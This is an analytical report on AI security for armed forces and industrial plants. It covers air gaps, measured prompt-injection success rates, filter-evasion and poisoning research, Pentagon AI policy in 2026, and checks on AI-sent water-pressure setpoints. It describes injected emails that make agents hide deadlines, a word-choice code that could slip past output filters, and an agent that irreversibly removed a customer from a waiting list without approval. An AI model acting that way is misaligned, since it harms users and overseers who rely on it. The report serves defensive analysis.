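An AI system's outputs may have to leave the isolated network. A supplier that receives an order for 400 tank engines learns something about the state of the army's tanks, and so does anyone spying on the supplier. If the model runs in a company's data centre, questions have to leave the network and answers have to come back, but a single one-way diode can't allow both. The NCSC warns against working around this with two diodes facing opposite ways and ordinary software handling the untrusted data on the protected side.

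Remote support lets the agent's supplier find out why the agent's predictions are wrong. The NCSC recommends routing this access through a staff-monitored intermediate machine outside the protected network and opening the connection only when someone needs it. This reduces the risk, but an attacker who steals an engineer's login could still use it to begin an attack.

Finally, the agent needs permission to act, such as an account that can place orders. Anyone who can influence the agent can then do harm through that account, even though the account adds no new way into the network.

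Several of these needs shrink or disappear if the model runs wholly inside the isolated network:

| Channel | Model in a company's data centre | Model inside the isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Answers come in constantly | Only material that originates outside |
| Model updates in | None, because the company updates its own copy | Occasional, by hand or through a gateway |
| Outputs out | Every question and the data it contains | Only results that outsiders need |
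| Remote support | The company already controls the model | None, if the army's own staff can maintain it |
| Permission to act | Needed if the agent acts | Needed if the agent acts |

If the army also gave up automatic ordering and had the model print a list for a clerk, the model could work from the mechanics' records alone and would need no permanent connection.

AI can therefore do some valuable jobs without outside connections. It is more likely to need them for jobs that involve outsiders, such as buying parts. Isolation also means the army has to buy its own computers, train people to run them and put up with a model that may be months behind the latest one.

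### Prompt injection

Isolating a system does not remove the model's weaknesses. Prompt injection, for example, works because a language model processes its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best measurements of how easily outside material can fool AI agents. They come from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool agents built on 13 leading models. Contestants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, and had to use it to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent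 emails, and the text of a fake marketing email has to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. The rate was 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the other models in between. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool, and which company trained a model seemed to matter more than how capable it was. Some of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the competition, but contestants could not see which model they were attacking.

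A low rate per attempt gives little protection against a patient attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be:

| Attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

Real attempts differ from this because some tasks are much harder to subvert than others. Every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results. Contestants also had the unusual advantages of seeing the agent's earlier conversation, knowing exactly which action to trigger and watching what happened before trying again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, but they did not test longer attacks in which the attacker responds to what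 the agent does.

Isolation takes away most of those advantages. Someone who plants text in a supplier's catalogue may never learn whether the army's agent read it. But if the army uses a commercial model, the attacker may be able to rent the same one and practise on it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the army uses can still practise.

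### What defences achieve

Many defences look better in tests than they are, because the tests use a fixed list of attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrote its attacks to get past them. One filter blocked every fixed attack on agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but let 28 per cent of the rewritten attacks succeed. Attacks also tended to work better when the user's request was vague. "Order whatever we need" leaves more room for a planted instruction than "order 20 oil filters".

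Training a model to resist attacks helps a lot. *SecPO* (October 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using three automated attackers that were allowed repeated tries. They succeeded 84.6 to 95.1 per cent of the time against an earlier form of training. The new training reduced this to between 7.0 and 12.3 per cent, even though it had not used those three methods of attack. However, an attacker would probably still try to take over a supply system if the chance of success were one in ten.

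Checks outside the model can be stronger than the model's own defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine set-ups in which a model held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a separate program that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which suggests a true leak rate below about 1 in 5,000 for attacks of the same kind.

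How well such a filter works depends on what it has to look for. Its designers can describe a password exactly, but not every possible hint about a war plan. A code that hides information in the choice between words like "start" and "begin" would probably get past it.

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. Ordinary software could refuse any order above £500 or to an unlisted supplier, whatever the model had read. *AutoDojo* found that defences built into the surrounding system gave some protection even against adaptive attacks. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the field may be repeating its earlier mistake, because nobody yet knew whether limits on actions would survive a strong attack designed to beat them. Even a perfectly enforced limit allows some harm, since an attacker could have the agent order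 the wrong £400 part every day.

### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

Unlike prompt injection, data poisoning happens while a model is being trained. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, warns that poisoned data could make a military system miss its targets or mistake friendly forces for hostile ones. An air gap around the finished model does not help, because the fault is already in it.

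Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of different sizes from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough in every case, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest and learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. In the biggest training run, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the data.

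As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned produced gibberish, which is much easier to teach than stealing files. The largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The experiment makes poisoning by a small group more plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make an army's AI agent steal files.

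An attacker can also interfere with a supplier, much as Stuxnet's makers used contractors, and AI adds more suppliers. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal under which Anthropic's models reached the Pentagon's classified networks through software from Palantir and cloud services from Amazon. A weakness at any of the three companies might affect the security of those networks. A longer supply chain is not always weaker, since large suppliers may have better security teams than a defence ministry could build for itself, but the buyer has more companies to check.

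### Leaks between users and plain mistakes

Isolation protects a secret network from outsiders, but the people inside are not supposed to see everything either. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, so an analyst working on Iraq can't read reports from agents in China. If an agency trained one model on all its files, the analyst might be able to learn what is in those reports by asking the model.

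Telling the model not to reveal secrets is not enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, three leading models with their default safety settings revealed every secret they held, two of them within ten rounds of attack. Keeping the secrets out of the model is safer. German describes systems that store documents in separate libraries and let the model look up only those that the user is cleared to read, so the analyst would get nothing when asking about China.

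Separate libraries also make the model less useful, because it can't use a report about Iraq to explain a puzzle in a file about China. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, calls this a Catch-22, because a model given enough information to do its job ends up holding too much. Most of the people German interviewed sell such systems, and the article reports no measured leakage rates with or without them.

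A model can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. An army's ordering agent might similarly get parts for one unit by cancelling another unit's order. Better barriers around the network would not prevent such mistakes, because both the agent and its instructions are legitimate.

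### An AI agent as a trusted insider

Isolation mostly keeps outsiders out, so it works badly against insiders. Like an insider, an AI agent with wide access has genuine logins, and the network records its actions as authorised. In an Air Force Times article, Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compares an agent under an attacker's influence to a spy in the ranks.

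Unlike a human spy, the agent can be recruited without a bribe and can't be deterred by the threat of prison. If an army runs a hundred copies of the same agent, one planted text might compromise them all. But an army can also record everything an agent does, switch it off at once, and control its access far more precisely than it can control what an employee overhears.

Caspi recommends limiting access, since no one can fully prevent prompt injection. The agent is then like an insider who can't leave one room. In the maintenance example, each extra permission makes the agent more useful and also more dangerous:

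| Permission | What the army gains | What an attacker could do through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read one depot's records and draft orders | Forecasts and less paperwork | Mislead the clerk who approves the orders |
| Also read every depot's records | Spare parts can move to where they are needed | Build up a picture of the whole army's readiness |
| Also place orders without approval | Parts arrive sooner | Waste money and leave vehicles without parts |

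A clerk who approves a machine's orders is a safeguard only if the clerk checks them, and people often approve what a machine proposes without checking. The gains and dangers also don't grow at the same rate. If ordering takes three weeks and the clerk's approval takes an hour, removing the clerk saves almost no time and greatly increases the possible harm. Sharing records between depots might be worth much more than removing the clerk.

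This suggests adding permissions one at a time and keeping only those whose benefits justify the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advises introducing agents gradually, for low-risk tasks and with strict controls on their privileges. A government that follows this advice gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive, which is hard to do if it believes a rival is not following it.

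### AI as a defender

Refusing AI has security disadvantages too, because AI can find and repair flaws in the software a network already uses. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a competition for automated systems that did this without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

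A defender without such tools may face attackers who have them. In September 2025 the Virginia National Guard, power companies and other essential services practised defending networks against an AI attacker. Andre Slonopas, a Guard member and former army cyber officer, told the Air Force Times that the human team was "absolutely defeated", even though the organisers had left the attacker's traffic unencrypted so that the team could see it. He concluded that defensive AI should be cheaper, and guessed that a $30,000 licence could make one person at a water company as effective as 40.

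Neither event shows whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. DARPA's systems faced no opponent trying to exploit the flaws first, and the defenders in Virginia had no comparable AI. Slonopas's account is one participant's description, not a published measurement. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on the same network several times, with AI on neither side, on one side, and on both.

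Isolated systems are a particular worry because finding a flaw is faster than fixing it everywhere. Suppose that attackers and defenders discover a flaw on the same day. The attackers need 30 days to build a working attack. The defenders need 20 days to write a repair and 40 more to test it, carry it into the system and install it, so the system is exposed for 30 days. If AI makes both the attack and the writing of the repair ten times faster, the attackers need 3 days and the defenders need 42, because testing, carrying in and installing the repair still take 40. The system is then exposed for 39 days, even though AI sped up both sides' programming equally.

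The result reverses if defenders find the flaw first, which they often can because they can examine their own software before anyone uses it. But some old industrial equipment no longer gets security updates. The NCSC advises owners to separate such equipment from the rest of the network until they can replace it. Using AI to find flaws in this equipment can therefore help owners decide where to add barriers, but it can't remove the flaws.

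Running an AI defender on an isolated network brings back the problem of access. The agent has to see the whole network to search it for intruders, and it needs the power to shut systems down to stop them. An attacker who fooled the agent would gain the same view and the same power. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate suggested monitoring AI agents in real time, logging what they do and keeping a way to halt them.

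## How urgency changes the rules inside armed forces

American weapons had serious security flaws well before anyone offered the armed forces AI agents. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed security tests that the Department of Defense ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), testers found that nearly all of these weapons had flaws that could make the weapon's mission fail.

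A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up passwords on the internet, because nobody had changed the defaults that came with commercial software. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice the test teams' attacks. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system while it was in use, but the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. In a third test, the alarm software detected the attack, but operators had stopped looking at it because it always showed red. One weapons programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in its previous test, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

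These results may exaggerate the danger, since testers received information an enemy might lack, and engineers could still repair a weapon before troops used it. GAO thought the tests were more likely to miss problems than to overstate them. Testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced methods, and most tests lasted a few days or weeks, whereas a hostile state could spend years on one target.

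Many officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons nobody had tested. Several mentioned that weapons seldom connect directly to the internet. But radio and radar receivers also take in outside signals, so an attacker can have more ways into a weapon than its designers realise. These officials didn't think they had lost much security, so they had not knowingly traded it for capability.

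GAO blamed the flaws on weapons' growing dependence on software and networks, and on the department's failure until recently to make weapon security a priority. This supports the claim that adding connections exposes systems to new attacks. It is little evidence about the role of rivalry, because GAO did not trace the neglect to fear of another country.

The department extended its network-security rules to weapons from 2014, but progress was uneven. In 2021 GAO found that three of five weapons contracts it examined had no cyber-security requirements when the department awarded them. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a more recent GAO review of weapons testing in general. GAO found that companies that bring complex products to market quickly involve testers early and test repeatedly, which the department's policies for its most expensive kinds of programme mostly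 didn't require. It concluded that better testing could make buying weapons faster, presumably because a flaw is easier to fix in a design than in a finished weapon.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a six-page AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued two other memoranda the same day. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, treats the three documents as one plan to move at wartime speed.

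Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models at every classification level. Each project had six months to give its users a working demonstration.

In the memorandum, whose slogan is "speed wins," Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy their systems and to report the results every month. The office also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

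Hegseth asked for "secure" agents and for data sharing that follows security guidelines, but not for any regular measure of security, such as the number of intrusions or failed tests. A manager whose budget depends on usage has little reason to spend a month looking for flaws that might never be discovered otherwise.

### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI researchers usually use the word to mean how far a system does what its designers or users intend. If he meant the same, he was accepting systems that sometimes do something else, such as an agent that cancels one unit's order to fill another's.

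Imperfect alignment could loosely include an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a supplier's catalogue, but not a stolen password. So Hegseth came close to saying that his department would knowingly accept danger to stay ahead, though he did not say that it would accept weaker networks.

Hegseth asserted, in the terms of the two-state game, that the gain in position from military AI in general outweighs the expected harm. He did not estimate either quantity or say what level of harm would change his mind. That is a weakness, because the answer should depend on the system. Someone can correct a mistake in a travel claim drafted by a program, but a mistake by an agent that helps to choose targets may kill the wrong people, and delaying that agent by a month might do much less harm.

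### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also wanted to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The department's experience with weapons suggests 30 days is very little time. Officials on one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. An office chatbot is much easier to test than a weapon, but Hegseth wanted rapid updates at every level of the armed forces.

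Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days, and a security review takes 90 days, starting on the day of release. The newest approved model is always between 90 and 150 days old. To meet the 30-day target, reviewers could do a third of the work, do all of it three times as fast, or get an early copy from the company and start 60 days before the release. The last option gives up no testing, so the deadline doesn't have to reduce security, but it will if reviewers can't start early and nobody is willing to miss the deadline.

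Quick updates can also improve security, since companies often train new models to resist attacks that worked on old ones. But more capable models are not reliably harder to fool, and every update has to cross the barrier around a classified network. With four suppliers each releasing one model every 60 days, the department would have to bring in about 24 models a year.

### Waivers and shared approvals

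Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. His list of "blockers" included testing, certification, contracting and hiring. It also included authorizations to operate, the formal approvals that follow a security review and that US government systems need before use.

Many of the department's protections are internal rules rather than statutes, including the instruction that details how systems are approved and the directive on autonomous weapons. The board can't abolish security reviews, because federal law still requires agencies to protect their information, but it has much influence over how much checking is considered enough.

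The memorandum also pushes offices to accept each other's approvals, so that a system needs to pass only one review. If a review misses a particular flaw 20 per cent of the time, two independent reviews will both miss it only 4 per cent of the time, so sharing approvals makes a missed flaw more likely. The added risk is much smaller if the second team would only repeat the first team's checklist, which adds months and finds almost nothing new.

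### Refusals to share data

Any part of the department that refuses a data request from the CDAO now has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the dispute or refer it to the deputy secretary. Hegseth still requires recipients to have a security clearance and a valid purpose. He was also addressing a real problem, because offices do withhold data that others need.

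The under secretary who judges the dispute is also in charge of the office that wants the data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, records that the department placed that office, the CDAO, under the same official in August 2025. The under secretary also sets up the board that grants waivers and receives the monthly reports on speed. A careful under secretary could still side with the objectors, but nothing in the arrangement rewards doing so.

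Hegseth also gave the armed services 30 days to hand over up-to-date catalogues of their data at all classification levels, along with the interfaces and means of accessing it. Such a catalogue helps a developer find useful records, but it would be just as helpful to a spy.

### Commercial models on secret networks

In May 2026 the department made agreements to put commercial AI models on its secret and more highly classified networks. Press reports said it had cut the time for approving them from 18 months or more to under three months.

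That is at least a sixfold cut, but it doesn't show how much security the department gave up, if any. An 18-month review can be 18 months of testing by engineers, or it can include 15 months of waiting for signatures, which could be eliminated without reducing security. To know whether the department cut testing or waiting, an outsider would need to know how many hours testers spent on each system before and after the change, and how many flaws they found.

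GenAI.mil has also grown quickly, from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to the under secretary, Emil Michael, cited in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. This is the department's own count, and it doesn't show how often people use the platform or what for.

Some military uses of AI are administrative. ChatAI reports that one Pentagon team had AI draft a report to Congress and afterwards called it the best report the team had written in five years. Congress required more than 1,400 reports from the department by 2020, up from just over 500 in 2000, a workload that would make AI's help attractive even without competition from China.

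The department still keeps some checks, even when they slow it down. It spent months on security testing before it approved ChatGPT. That delay was fairly easy to accept, though, because staff could already use Google's Gemini.

Plans to let AI companies train models on classified data go further than the May agreements require. Engineers have no dependable way to remove what a model has learned from a secret document short of retraining it, so the department would have to restrict the whole model to people cleared to read its training data. But the model might interpret military reports much better than one trained on the public internet.

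### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

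The department replied that elected governments and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. It did not want to find out during an operation that a company objected. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and by April two federal courts had reached conflicting preliminary decisions.

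Both positions are reasonable on their own terms, and the dispute was more about control than speed. A department that cared only about speed would have had good reason to keep a supplier whose models already worked. The department gave up that supplier, at least for a while, to avoid depending on a company's permission. This can be seen as preparation for war against a strong rival, but a government with no rival might also object to needing a contractor's permission.

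### What the auditors found in 2026

Since 2021 the Pentagon has had six principles for what it calls responsible AI, which include oversight, testing and monitoring systems while they are in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the principles come from a memo and not a departmental instruction. This makes them weaker than they sound.

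For its review, which came out on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles. The other answers were less comfortable:

| What officials said about their project | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using it in operations | 6 |
| Its requirements did not match the responsible AI principles | 4 |
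| They did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it in use | 3 |

The six who had identified risks may be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because an AI system can start to fail when the enemy changes its equipment or tactics. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still decide on monitoring.

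GAO asked about ten projects, fewer than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February 2026. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO selected the projects rather than sampling them at random, so the results should not be generalised to the whole department.

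The evidence about the CDAO's own work is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. Military Times reports that the CDAO's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties in that period that more cooperation could have eased.

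However, the council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth wrote that speed wins. Officials said that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, and that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts because the CDAO was being reorganised. All of this is neglect, and some of it dates from the previous administration, when the official line was much more cautious. The memorandum can't have caused it, though it gives nobody much reason to fix it.

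The department accepted GAO's recommendations to staff the division and give the council a charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO argued that both steps would speed up adoption, because troops are quicker to use a system they trust. Three senators had written to the department in September, worried that it was putting experiments with AI ahead of governing them.

### Fewer independent testers

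Congress set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's own managers would judge whether it worked. In 2018, GAO took some of its evidence about weapon security from the office's annual reports. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to about 45. He said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

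Hegseth may have been right about some of the redundancy. The armed services also run their own tests, and no public evidence shows that the cuts let a particular flaw through. But the cuts also make such evidence harder to find. If the office reports fewer flaws in the next few years, that may be because the weapons improved or because fewer people were looking for flaws.

### China's armed forces

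Chinese military writers share many of GAO's concerns. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. Chinese experts doubted that their armed forces had the data and testing methods that AI needs. They also worried about the security of the networks it would depend on and whether commanders could trust it.

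Some of these problems are worse for China. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Hegseth counted two decades of such data among America's advantages.

Experts' worries in journal articles don't show that China is holding back. American experts have worried in public for years without stopping the memorandum. China also publishes no reports on its weapons comparable to GAO's, so outsiders can't count its unfilled posts or failed tests. American planners would have trouble telling whether China is adopting military AI more or less carefully than the United States.

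Chinese planners can read in an official American document that delay is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. If Scharre is right that such talk makes rivals cut back on testing, this statement could lead China to test its own systems less.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Hegseth described the situation as a race, and at one point as an "AI arms race". He wrote of adversaries and of updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt, but he named no rival country and no weapon that a rival had fielded. This is weaker evidence than Fravel found for China, where a particular war changed the country's strategy.

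Hegseth also claimed that the United States was already ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most reckless state is often a little behind. A state that is ahead might still hurry if it thought its rival was close, but the memorandum would then probably include some indication of how close.

One way to test the motive is to ask whether officials would have wanted the same change if the United States had no military rival:

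| Change | Reasons that officials gave | Likely without a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| New models within 30 days | Staying ahead, and keeping up with commercial AI | In part: any large organisation wants current software |
| Refusals to share data justified within seven days | Data gives no advantage if developers can't use it | In part: offices that hoard data annoy everyone |
| "Any lawful use" in contracts | Suppliers should not limit lawful operations | Probably |
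| Half the test office's staff cut | Savings, redundant work and faster delivery | Probably |
| Responsible AI posts left empty | Reorganisation | Yes |
| Delay ranked as worse than imperfect alignment | A race for military dominance | Hardly |

The right-hand column is a judgement, and someone who defends the race explanation could dispute several rows. For instance, cutting the test office might have met much more resistance in a country that felt safe.

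Other officials gave different motives. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael promises that the department will match the speed of America's AI industry, which means that companies in California set the pace rather than an army in Asia. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, describes economic competitiveness as mixed in with military modernisation. Politics also played a part, since Hegseth used the same memorandum to ban models with what he called ideological "tuning".

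Impatience with bureaucracy may be the most common motive. In his January speech, Hegseth complained about committees that take months or years. Many people who have dealt with the Pentagon would agree with him, including some who don't believe in an AI race but find it a useful argument for reducing the bureaucracy they already opposed.

The reorganisation of the CDAO shows how hard it is to infer motives from decisions. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as a mark of higher priority. When the department moved it down a level in 2025, some analysts warned that its AI work would suffer. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, claims in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has made the office faster. The move is easier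 to explain as a response to an arms race if Mapes is right than if the analysts are.

Civilian agencies have no enemy army to keep up with, but in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for a token $1, and the government encouraged agencies to take them. So a good deal of GenAI.mil would probably exist without competition from China. The effect of rivalry is clearest in the last row of the table. A pensions office might adopt AI quickly, but its head would find it very hard to tell staff to judge risks "as if we were at war".

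## AI in power, water and industrial control

Water companies don't have to keep up with a military rival, but a mistake in their software can burst a main or send untreated water to people's taps. The harm AI could do there depends on how much of the equipment it can control.

A pumping station might have to keep a town's water mains at a pressure of 4 bar, called the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual pressure and sends it to a controller, a small, rugged computer that compares the reading with the setpoint. If the pressure has dropped to 3.8 bar, the controller speeds up the pump slightly and then checks again, many times a minute. A separate device, the safety trip, stops the pump if the pressure reaches 7 bar, whatever the controller is doing.

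Operators monitor the process on screens in a control room, where a supervisory system collects readings from many controllers and sends them new setpoints. AI can use the readings to predict when a pump will fail or to suggest a setpoint to an operator. It has direct control only when it sends setpoints to the controllers itself.

### How plants became connected

Until the 1980s, most control systems ran on specialised equipment with few links to the outside world. Owners then replaced much of it with ordinary computers and network cables, which were cheaper. Managers wanted production figures, so engineers connected control rooms to office networks. Manufacturers wanted to diagnose faults remotely, so they got dial-up lines and later internet connections. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* adds that repair crews now rely on mobile apps,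 and that companies share process data widely for analysis.

Attackers used such links well before current AI. In December 2015, intruders in the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors used stolen logins to reach the control systems and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) reports that 19.6 million industrial devices and services were visible on the public internet in 2024, 332 per cent more than in 2023. The number of internet addresses hosting them rose by only 42 per cent, so part of the increase may come from scanners recognising more of the devices and services that were already online. Several of the most common products manage heating and other building services rather than power stations. The same research found that more than 70 per cent of attacks on industrial systems start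 in office networks.

Many plants were connected to outside networks years before anyone offered them a language model. This weakens the last claim of the five-step argument, that AI opens systems that isolation had protected. But AI can give owners a new reason to let an outside computer send commands to the plant, whereas many of the older connections only sent readings out.

### How many plants let AI send commands

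The most direct evidence comes from *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey of industrial organisations by the SANS Institute, an American company that trains security specialists. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37 per cent of the organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26 per cent, respondents were unsure whether the AI could do so.

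The first 26 per cent is a share of AI deployments, so the share of all organisations is much smaller. Suppose 1,000 organisations answered and each of the 370 with AI had one deployment. About 96, just under 10 per cent of the 1,000, would have AI that could send commands to their equipment. If the unsure answers came from the same 370, another 96 would not know whether theirs could, and the true number would be between 96 and 192. That number would be lower if pilots did not count as operational deployments.

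An owner can easily be unsure whether the AI can send commands, because one company may supply it, another host it, and a third make the equipment it reaches. Michael Hoffman, who wrote up the survey, found that no single party documents whether the combination can do so. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that in a separate survey, sponsored by security companies, only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations.

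A voluntary survey can show that such connections exist and that some owners don't understand their own. But people who worry about AI or have recently had an incident may be more likely to answer, so the survey can't establish how common these connections are in plants worldwide. Help Net Security also doesn't report the number of respondents, so readers can't calculate the sampling error.

In SANS's general survey of industrial security, the share of organisations that reported an incident in the previous year rose from 22 per cent in 2025 to 34 per cent in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). The number of respondents also rose, from 330 in the SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) to 696 a year later. Two random samples of those sizes would very rarely differ so much by chance, but these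 samples weren't random, and the second survey may have reached different kinds of company.

### A setpoint on its way from the cloud

Suppose the water company pays a firm to run an AI model in a distant data centre that chooses the water pressure. At midnight the model picks 3.6 bar, because lower pressure at night saves electricity and reduces leaks. An attacker who has broken into the connection between the data centre and the controller changes the number before it arrives.

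Hoffman recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller. The water company could use three:

- **Value limit:** the system rejects any setpoint below 3 bar or above 6.
- **Rate limit:** the setpoint in use can't change by more than 0.1 bar a minute.
- **Human sign-off:** an operator has to approve anything outside the usual range of 3.5 to 4.5 bar.

What happens next depends on what the attacker sends:

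| Corrupted setpoint | Value limit | Rate limit | Human sign-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 bar | Rejects it | Not reached | Not reached | Pressure stays at 4 bar |
| 5.8 bar | Lets it through | Spreads the rise over 18 minutes | Operator can refuse | No harm if the operator checks, and possibly burst joints if not |
| 3.5 and 4.5 bar in turn, every ten seconds | Lets it through | Keeps each swing below 0.02 bar | Not required | Pressure barely moves |
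| 4.4 bar every night | Lets it through | Lets it through | Not required | Higher bills and more leaks |

The third attack would be dangerous without a rate limit, because rapid pressure changes send shock waves through pipes and can crack them. The fourth gets past every check only because it does so little damage. Tighter limits would catch it but would also block some of the changes the company wants the AI to make.

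The checks also have to come after the point where the attacker gets in. If the operator approves 3.6 bar on the AI firm's website and the attacker changes it afterwards, the approval gives no protection. A value limit inside the controller is harder to bypass, unless the attacker can reprogram the controller. In that case the company depends on the safety trip, which should not be on the same network. An attacker could also falsify the pressure readings, much as Stuxnet hid the true speed of the centrifuges. The model could then pick a harmful setpoint, and the operator would see a good reason to approve it.

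Control systems already apply similar checks to the numbers operators type in, so a plant doesn't need new technology to use them. The checks also guard against ordinary errors by the model.

### What the agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether an established technology could do the job. In their example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The AI needs sensor readings and maintenance records but does not need to control the generator. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back into it.

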